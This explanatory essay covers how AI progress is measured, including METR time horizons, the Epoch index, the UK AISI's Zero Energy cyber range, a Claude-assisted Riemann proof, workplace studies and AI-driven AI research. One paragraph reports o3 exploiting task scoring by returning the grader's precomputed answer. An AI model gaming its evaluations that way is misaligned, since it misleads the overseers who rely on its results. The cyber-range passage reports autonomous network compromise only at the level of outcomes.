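AI models reach near-top scores on benchmarks so quickly that no single benchmark covers many years of progress, and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that scores from different benchmarks can't be joined into one trend line. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tried to solve this by measuring every task by the time it takes a skilled person. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes the resulting chart as an obsession among AI researchers and investors. The article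 says METR is funded mainly by philanthropies and receives free computing credits from the major AI companies.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) sets out the method. METR first timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks that took from a few seconds to many hours. One of the longer tasks, which Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, describes, is to write code that matches payments across currencies and time zones. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and the recorded human time is 23 hours and 37 minutes. METR then had each model attempt each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fitted a curve to the results:

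chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂h − log₂t)))

Here t is the time people need for a task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure chooses h, the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6. With that value, a model with a 12-hour horizon completes about 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 26% of 40-hour tasks.

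A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a task in much less than 12 hours. It also can't necessarily do everything a person can do in 12 hours, since nearly all the tasks are about software.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) shows the horizon growing from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024.

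The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had few harder ones. Having a small number of tasks also makes the estimate less precise. If a model attempts 30 different 12-hour tasks and solves 15, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%, which on a typical curve puts its horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. When METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not give reliable values above that.

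Critics also object to the 50% standard. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues that unreliability is their main problem and that a chart of 50% success doesn't address it. He adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. METR publishes horizons at 80%, and these are much shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon is 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. By the formula, a model with a β of 0.6 and a 12-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of about 2.4 hours at 80%. If the curve held at the extremes, the horizon would be about 24 minutes at 95% and less than 4 minutes at 99%.

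How much this matters depends on how serious a failure would be. If a program can check the answer, a company can run the model several times and keep an attempt that passes, so a 50% success rate is plenty. A hospital that can't check the answer needs a rate much closer to 99%.

Some models also cheat. In 2025 METR found that o3, an OpenAI model, tried to exploit the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks. In one case METR asked for a faster program, but the model found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already computed. METR counts the cheating it detects as failure. Undetected cheating makes the horizon too long, but counting every cheat as a failure can make it too short, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

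In November 2026 METR released an update with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the technology publication The Information, that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

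### From 12 hours to a month

A common way to turn these measurements into a forecast is to ask when the horizon will reach a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours. Starting from the 12 hours of Opus 4.6, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

At 89 days per doubling, this takes about 11 months from February 2026, which gives January 2027. At four months per doubling it takes 15 months, and at seven months it takes 27, which gives May 2028. The starting point matters as much as the pace. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of METR's confidence interval:

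| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | 89 days each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.1 | 15 months | 20 months | 35 months |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 11 months | 15 months | 27 months |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months |

The November update allows a rough check. If the horizon rose from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September, when GPT-6 Astra came out, it doubled about 1.7 times in seven months, or once every four months. This fits the middle column, though METR used different tasks for the two figures. About two more doublings would bring the horizon from 40 hours to a month of work.

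Stricter standards push the date back. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 2.3 doublings on a typical curve, or about nine months if each doubling takes four months. METR timed skilled programmers who were mostly new to the code in question, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Measuring tasks in the hours of an expert who is ten times faster adds 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. If those people were all slow by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same.

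So if the gap between the tests and real work stays constant, these objections delay the date but don't remove it. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about the tasks their staff give to AI. He estimates that the horizon on this work at 80% success is about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times longer. A constant gap of 33 times would delay the date by five doublings, or 20 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. In that case, METR's trend can't be used to predict when models will reach a month-long horizon on real work.

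Naam's comparison also has a weakness, because the 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as stated. Suppose 15% of the requests are too vague for the model to complete, whatever their length. To succeed 80% of the time overall, the model must complete 94% of the others, and on a typical curve this alone cuts the horizon to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. Naam tries to correct for this, and says his conclusions don't depend much on the size of the correction. Four months is also a short time to establish a trend. His evidence is still the best reason to doubt that horizons on tests and horizons at work are growing at the same rate.

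### Tasks that a program can score

Much of the gap probably comes from how METR and other testers choose tasks. They need answers that somebody can mark quickly and consistently, so they tend to leave out work without such answers. Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones: software scores all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, and few punish mistakes or require efficient use of a limited resource. Lee adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether somebody did it well.

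Developers also find checkable tasks the easiest to train on, so models improve fastest on the work that is easiest to measure. A chart of such tasks will therefore overstate progress on work as a whole, even if nobody cheats and every test item is sound.

METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's report on the results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Judgement is improving too, but nobody can measure it well enough to calculate a doubling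 time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI takes a broader approach by combining the scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

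expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

The number a sets how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores together, which puts benchmarks that share some models on one scale. Suppose model A scores 60% on an easy test and 5% on a hard one, while model B scores 95% and 50%. If model C has taken only the hard test and scored 50%, the index rates it about level with B, which implies that it would score about 95% on the easy test. Epoch can therefore compare models released years apart, even if they never took the same test.

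The units are arbitrary, and Epoch chose them so that GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, o1 about 142 in December 2024 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. Epoch later estimated, using data to September 2026, that the best score had risen 14 points a year since September 2024. The pace among released models therefore increased once, in 2024, and has been fairly steady since.

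The trend may be different for unreleased models. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in November 2026 and estimated that the company's own version of the index had risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Naam notes that the public record also shows Anthropic speeding up, but that much of this was catching up with rivals.

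Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points on Epoch's index has corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. This matches METR's recent trend but isn't independent evidence for it, because the five-point figure was fitted to METR's results.

### The UK's Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can attack computer networks. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that models' success rate on apprentice-level security tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* records that in November 2025 AISI estimated that models' time horizon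 for this kind of work was doubling every eight months, that in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and that two newer models then exceeded the revised trend.

AISI's harder tests take place on a "cyber range", a simulated company network in which the model must complete a whole attack by itself. On the earlier ranges, AISI planted a path of weaknesses for the model to find. Its latest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted path. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

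On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs on the institute's hardened cyber range. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs don't prove that a model always succeeds, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 only about 5% of the time.

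A fault in the network's configuration helped the models by giving them access to internal systems that they should have had to reach by breaking in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's statement that they therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise", though without login credentials. The results are thus evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, not of whether they could get in. AISI plans to fix the fault and test both starting positions separately.

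Other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's usual protections, and no security staff were watching. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

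The failed prediction is informative because the people who built the range knew its defences better than anyone and had said in advance how long they thought it would hold. The setup error may explain part of their mistake, but it can't easily explain why the Astra models always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, unless only the Astra models had the extra access. AISI also observed the models forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. This makes it less likely that they were repeating memorised attacks.

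### What a line through scores leaves open

These tests make a strong case for narrow superiority. GPT-6 Astra solved most of FrontierMath Tier 4 and completed Zero Energy. Few of the engineers who built it could do the first, and probably none could do both. Its superiority therefore covers a much wider range of tasks than that of a chess program or YouTube's recommender. The case would be stronger if testers gave the builders the same tasks with the same time and tools. AISI mainly compared the models with an older model and with its own expectations, and no human team took the test alongside them.

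To predict when AI will be generally superior to humans, a forecaster also needs to know what level on the chart counts as general superiority, and none of the charts shows this. Forecasters often choose a one-month horizon because a month sounds like a serious piece of work. But Marcus points out that a software engineer may oversee projects that last months or years. Going from a one-month horizon to one working year takes another 3.6 doublings, which is 14 months at the recent pace and more than two years at the older one. METR's data provide no basis for choosing one of these thresholds over the other.

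Equal distances on such a chart also may not represent equal gains in ability. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as one from 20 to 30, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property, so a straight or bending line may reflect the measure rather than the ability. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may be a bigger or smaller step than going from one month to two. If long projects mostly consist of short tasks in sequence, a model that can notice and repair its own mistakes might progress very quickly from projects that take weeks to ones that take years. If long projects depend on judgement that short tasks never require, the line could flatten when it reaches them.

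The charts also mostly leave out a system's weakest skills, and general superiority depends on those. Suppose a model's horizon for programming reaches a month in 2027, but it still can't judge which research project is worth a month of work. It would be an extraordinary programmer but would still need its makers to choose its work. We couldn't tell from the programming trend whether its judgement would catch up in 2028 or in 2045.

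The scores are nevertheless some evidence for "soon". Gains on unfamiliar tasks are more likely if general superiority is near, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 and Zero Energy both rose by a large amount within months. A likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 seems reasonable, which would raise a 20% belief to between 33% and 43%. The ratio should not be much higher, because we would also expect most of these results if checkable skills improved quickly while judgement lagged for decades. The benchmarks are also not independent evidence, since the latest scores on several of them come from a single model, GPT-6 Astra.

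## Reported feats and everyday work

Testers choose tasks they can mark, so their results don't show what AI systems achieve in practice. Evidence on this comes from reports of single achievements and from studies of ordinary work. Reports of achievements show what the best system has done at least once, usually with an expert using it and a great deal of computing power. To learn what typical users get from typical tools, we need studies of ordinary work. In late 2026 the two kinds of evidence give very different impressions. A mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. Researchers who studied programmers found that AI had increased the amount of code programmers wrote far more than the amount of software they released.

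### What the Riemann Hypothesis says

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann studied a function that begins as an endless sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s can be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. A standard technique extends the function to values of s where the sum has no finite value. At some of these values the function equals zero. Riemann conjectured that all the zeros, apart from a well-understood set at the negative even numbers, have a real part of exactly 1/2. On a graph, these other zeros would all lie on one straight line, called the critical line.

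The zeros control how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives the example of the primes below one million. There are 78,498 of them, and a formula from Carl Friedrich Gauss gives about 78,627, which is 129 too many. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x above a few thousand the error is smaller than

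√x × ln(x) / 8π

For one million, this limit is about 550. A computer can't establish the limit for every x by checking individual values, so the problem needed a proof.

### The August result

Claude played a part in two separate results on the Riemann hypothesis that are easy to confuse. In August 2026, Alpöge and Furman's *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 5/12, or about 41.7%, to about 67.25%. A report that the problem is still open and that only this percentage has risen was accurate in August but is now out of date.

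The proof turns the zeros in a given range into a large square table of numbers, a matrix. If the range contains N zeros, the numbers on the matrix's diagonal add up to about N. The squares of all its entries add up to about 4N/3, which can be calculated from the primes without assuming that the hypothesis is true. An inequality then gives a minimum for the zeros that lie on the line and are not repeated:

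zeros on the line ≥ 4 × diagonal sum − 2N − sum of squares = 4N − 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3

A better choice of one ingredient raises the figure from two thirds to 67.25%. But this method alone could not prove the full hypothesis. The facts about primes it uses also hold for certain related functions whose zeros do not all lie on the line, so a proof that used only those facts would also apply to those functions, for which the hypothesis is false.

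Alpöge and Furman state that Claude discovered and wrote the argument over two interactive sessions. People posed the problem, guided the investigation, organised the formal check and verified the proof. Earlier mathematicians had done much of the groundwork. Hugh Montgomery reached two thirds in 1973 by assuming the hypothesis, and more recent papers had identified the step that still depended on it. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, rebuilt the result from two older papers and asked whether somebody could have combined them 26 years before Claude did. *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (2026) reaches the result more directly. The August proof is therefore good evidence that a model can combine known tools in a way that specialists had missed, but weaker evidence that it can invent new ones.

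### The November proof and its checkers

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the whole hypothesis, and of a generalised version that covers a wider family of functions. He released about 17 million lines of code rather than an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another.

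A day later the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had established:

- The library already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
- Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem he proved was exactly the library's statement.
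- Several proof checkers, some by outside programmers, had accepted the proof.

Comparing the statements matters because code can prove something trivial under a famous name, for instance by redefining the zeta function. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public record of the checks. Citing that record, ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on three standard axioms. For the proof to be wrong, every checker would need a bug that let the same mistake through.

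That day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted an unfinished 940-page draft of a proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres (2026) records in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

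Alpöge's proof passed the checks, and Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called it extremely likely to be correct but said that no human understood it yet. Alpöge wrote in his announcement that a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and many newspapers repeated the figure. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he said three days later that he had been joking, but acknowledged that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material.

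On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and a more readable one of about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran several checking programs on the compact version, which found no errors, and broke the argument down into 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of its central ideas as building mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. For example, a positive whole number that is divisible by 1,000 can't be smaller than 1,000. The proof uses a conflict of this kind to rule out what it needs to.

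On 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published a six-page account of the proof's central mechanism, which MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) covers. Longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, relied heavily on AI. By the start of December, no independent mathematician had reviewed them in full, and nobody had documented a serious error in the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. But its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so the listing is little evidence of whether the proof is correct.

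### How much of the proof was Claude's

Alpöge was about as well prepared as a user could be. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, he graduated top of his class at Harvard, won the main American prize for student research in mathematics, and told an interviewer at the time that he dreamed of solving this problem. He worked on it with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November.

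That starting date matters because on 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that all the zeros lie at least a fixed distance from the edges of the region where they could lie. Alpöge's timeline begins with OpenAI's work. The step from there to the full proof was still very large. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that the weaker result had been a colossal shock and that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

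*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length a note in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge decided to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the search towards a comparable setting for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In one example he gives, the argument needed a chain of constructions, and Claude proposed a length for it that he expected to astonish other mathematicians. He has said that he does not yet understand all the mathematics in the proof.

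If this account is right, Claude did mathematics that Alpöge, one of the best-qualified people at Anthropic, could not have done in the same time. In that narrow sense, it surpassed one of its makers in his own field. But Alpöge hasn't published his prompts or said how much computing he used, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether his guidance saved a few days or made the proof possible.

### Results with less guidance, and disputes over credit

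The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October, written by an unreleased model, are better evidence of what a model can do with little help. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results, and Quanta Magazine counted 377, presumably because they grouped the work differently. Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to Torres's summary of Quanta's account. But the checking was less thorough. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, yet in mid-November Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London noted that nobody had run the stricter tests on many of them. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

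OpenAI's best-known claim, from September, concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time, and OpenAI announced a proof that it can. The company started work after hearing that rivals were close, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it used 10,000 AI agents and spent millions of dollars. ENTER.CO puts the figure at $15 million.

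The rivals were Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They had built on several years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who constructed breakdowns in fluids with an outside force acting on them. Buckmaster said OpenAI had reached its answer by the same route. Others accused the company of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which OpenAI strongly denies. If the route came from people, the feat was carrying out a plan very quickly, which would still be a great achievement but a smaller one than finding the plan.

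The formal check of this result is also less conclusive than it sounds. Torres describes a paper in which Alexander Bastounis and two co-authors argue that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. A computer can correctly accept the Lean version even if the written argument has a gap. This problem did not arise with the Riemann proof, because Alpöge had released no written argument to compare with the code. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, for a fluid with no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao classed their written proof as readable but incomplete.

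Credit is harder to assign outside mathematics. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Laboratory experiments can show that an enzyme works, but only the full record of the conversations could show whether the idea came from Claude or from what the group had typed into it.

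The rewrite of Bun in 11 days is better evidence of how fast the code was written than of how good it is. Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript code, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, also posed the August problem about zeros to Claude. Rewriting a program by hand can take a team many months, but the task suits AI unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do and its existing tests catch many mistakes automatically. Faults that no test covers show up only when people use the new program.

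### Failures that nobody counts

People announce successes, and they rarely publish a list of the problems on which their system got nowhere. Suppose a company tries 200 famous problems and has a 1% chance of solving each. The chance that it solves at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A company whose system fails 99% of the time will very probably have a spectacular result to announce if it tries enough problems. OpenAI's October total of about 700 results has the same weakness, because the success rate depends on how many problems the model tried. It would be 70% for 1,000 problems and 0.7% for 100,000.

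A correct proof is still correct despite the failures, but the failures affect how well we should expect the system to do on the next problem and how much that will cost.

The Riemann proof is less open to this objection than most feats. After earlier results, one could ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued after the proof that this problem was different because people had named it in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign. Alpöge has not said how many lines of attack failed, or whether Anthropic put similar effort into other prize problems, but nobody chose this problem after seeing which ones AI had solved.

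The proof is some evidence that general superiority will come soon, because it needed a long argument that drew on many branches of number theory. But Understanding AI suggests that the ability behind it may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. The proof also overlaps with the benchmark results as evidence, because developers train models heavily on mathematics that a program can check. For someone who has already counted those results, a further likelihood ratio of about 1.5 seems reasonable, which would raise a 33% belief to 43%.

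### What ordinary users get

In a September 2026 study comparing different stages of software work, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads had not risen to match. Such a gap can arise because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which 36 go on writing code. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours shrink to about 13. The other 64 hours, for deciding what to build, reviewing it and fixing what goes wrong, stay the same. The release now takes about 77 hours, so the team can produce 30% more releases in the same time. Even if the coding took no time, the team could produce only 56% more.

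More activity can also be a sign of waste. When a programmer accepts a long block of generated code and then replaces half of it, both the original code and the replacement count as activity. And if people were already using most of the software they wanted, new releases would get few downloads however good they were.

To measure how AI affects the same person's work on the same kind of task, researchers need to decide at random when that person may use it. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where METR allowed AI. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed they had saved 20%. This is a reason to be wary of surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

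METR repeated the experiment later that year with newer tools. Developers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, although the margin of error ranged from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. As the tools improve, fewer people are willing to work without them, so such experiments may miss the tasks on which AI helps most.

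The benefit also depends on what the user already knows. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers given an AI assistant that suggested replies. The workers resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average, but the least experienced gained far more and the most skilled hardly gained at all. The assistant had learned from earlier conversations, including those of the best workers, so it passed on their methods. It brought beginners closer to the experts' level but did nothing the experts could not do themselves.

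In February 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in biology with 153 beginners. Over eight weeks in a laboratory, one group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, numbers too small to rule out a real benefit or harm. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. Models that did well on written biology questions had therefore given beginners little measurable help in the laboratory, though the models of late 2026 might give more.

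### Whole jobs and prepared tasks

Researchers have also given AI systems paid work, and how they prepare it greatly affects the results. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks and supplied the files, and other professionals compared the results without knowing which came from a person. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human work in just under half the cases.

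A month later the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, which tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, including architectural plans, animations and video games. The best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept in place of the freelancer's on only 2.5% of the projects. Many of its files were damaged, incomplete or below professional quality.

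Both percentages are for models more than a year old, so they don't show what models can do at the end of 2026. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 71% on GDPval for a newer model. The difference between the two results is more useful, because models of the same generation looked nearly equal to professionals on GDPval and almost useless on the freelance projects. The GDPval tasks were well defined and came with everything the model needed. The freelance projects, which are closer to what an employer would mean by replacing a worker, took people a median of about 11 hours, often involved several kinds of file, and counted as failures if any important part was wrong.

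### Why the best and the average differ

Checking is one of the largest costs of ordinary AI use, and in mathematics Lean has removed most of it. Suppose a task takes a person an hour. The person lets an AI system try first, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the result is wrong. The average time is

time = checking time + chance of failure × 60 minutes

The result depends as much on the checking as on the system:

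| Chance that the AI result is right | Checking takes 10 minutes | Checking takes 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 75% | 25 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 90% | 16 minutes | 46 minutes |

A system that is right half the time saves 20 minutes when its work is easy to check and wastes 10 minutes when it isn't. Someone who skips the check saves the most time but accepts every mistake. Checking a Lean proof takes almost no human time, so a search can fail thousands of times and still be worthwhile.

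Models are more likely to fail when they lack context. The developers in METR's first experiment had worked on their projects for about five years on average, and they knew why earlier attempts had failed and what unwritten rules the code should follow. The model lacked this knowledge unless someone wrote it down, which also takes time. Mathematical problems are unusual because their statements contain nearly every requirement for a correct answer. Alpöge's expertise helped Claude find the proof, but the Lean kernel could check it without that expertise.

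Organisations also take time to change how they work. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records for 2023 and 2024. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, and the researchers found no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours. An office that saves an hour on each report gains little if it waits a week for a manager's approval. Slow adoption of this kind would hold down measured output even if the systems were already better than the staff.

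Modest gains in ordinary work are only weak evidence against the forecast. We would expect them if AI still lacked the reliability and judgement that most jobs need, but also in the early years of a technology that was about to overtake people. The studies also describe older models, since a careful trial takes a year or more to run and publish, and several generations of models can appear in that time. If we give this evidence a likelihood ratio of perhaps 0.8, a 43% belief in the forecast falls to about 38%. The evidence against the forecast would be stronger if the freelance test were repeated with the models that solve research mathematics and clients still rejected most of the work.

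## AI systems that help build AI systems

AI's effect on the few thousand people who build it matters more to the question of "soon" than its effect on ordinary workers. The trends in test scores and time horizons mostly come from years in which people did nearly all the work of building AI. If AI systems take over the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems (AI R&D automation), progress could be faster than those trends, and forecasts based on them would give dates that are too late. This could begin before AI is better than its makers in general, because a system that was better only at AI research could help them build one that was better at nearly everything.

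AI systems already help build AI systems on a small scale. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, an agent built on Gemini models that writes programs, tests them and keeps improving the best ones. It made one of the calculations used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A 1% saving barely brings the next model closer, but such improvements would matter far more if each one made the next come sooner.

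### Good's argument as a formula

Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. But the easiest improvements usually come first, so a better designer may also face harder problems. Researchers who study the question weigh these two effects with a simple formula. Let software quality mean how much useful work an AI system gets out of a fixed amount of computing power. Then

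software quality = (cumulative research)ʳ

Cumulative research is all the research done so far. If r is 1, doubling cumulative research doubles software quality. If r is 1.25, the same doubling multiplies quality by about 2.4, and if r is 0.75, by about 1.7.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. When software quality doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so research goes twice as fast. Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the last one, but the AI researchers now get through 2ʳ times as much work in a month:

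time for this doubling / time for the last one = 2 / 2ʳ = 2¹⁻ʳ

With r = 1.25, each doubling takes about 0.84 times as long as the one before, and progress speeds up. With r = 0.75, each takes about 1.19 times as long, and progress slows down. If the first doubling takes a year, the formula gives:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
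| 1.25 | 12 months | 10 months | 8.5 months | 7 months | 5 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.75 | 12 months | 14 months | 17 months | 20 months | 25 years |

Even the bottom row is fast compared with what a fixed team of people could do, because each doubling would take them twice as long as the last. Good's argument therefore has some force whenever r is above zero, but it leads to an explosion only when r is above 1.

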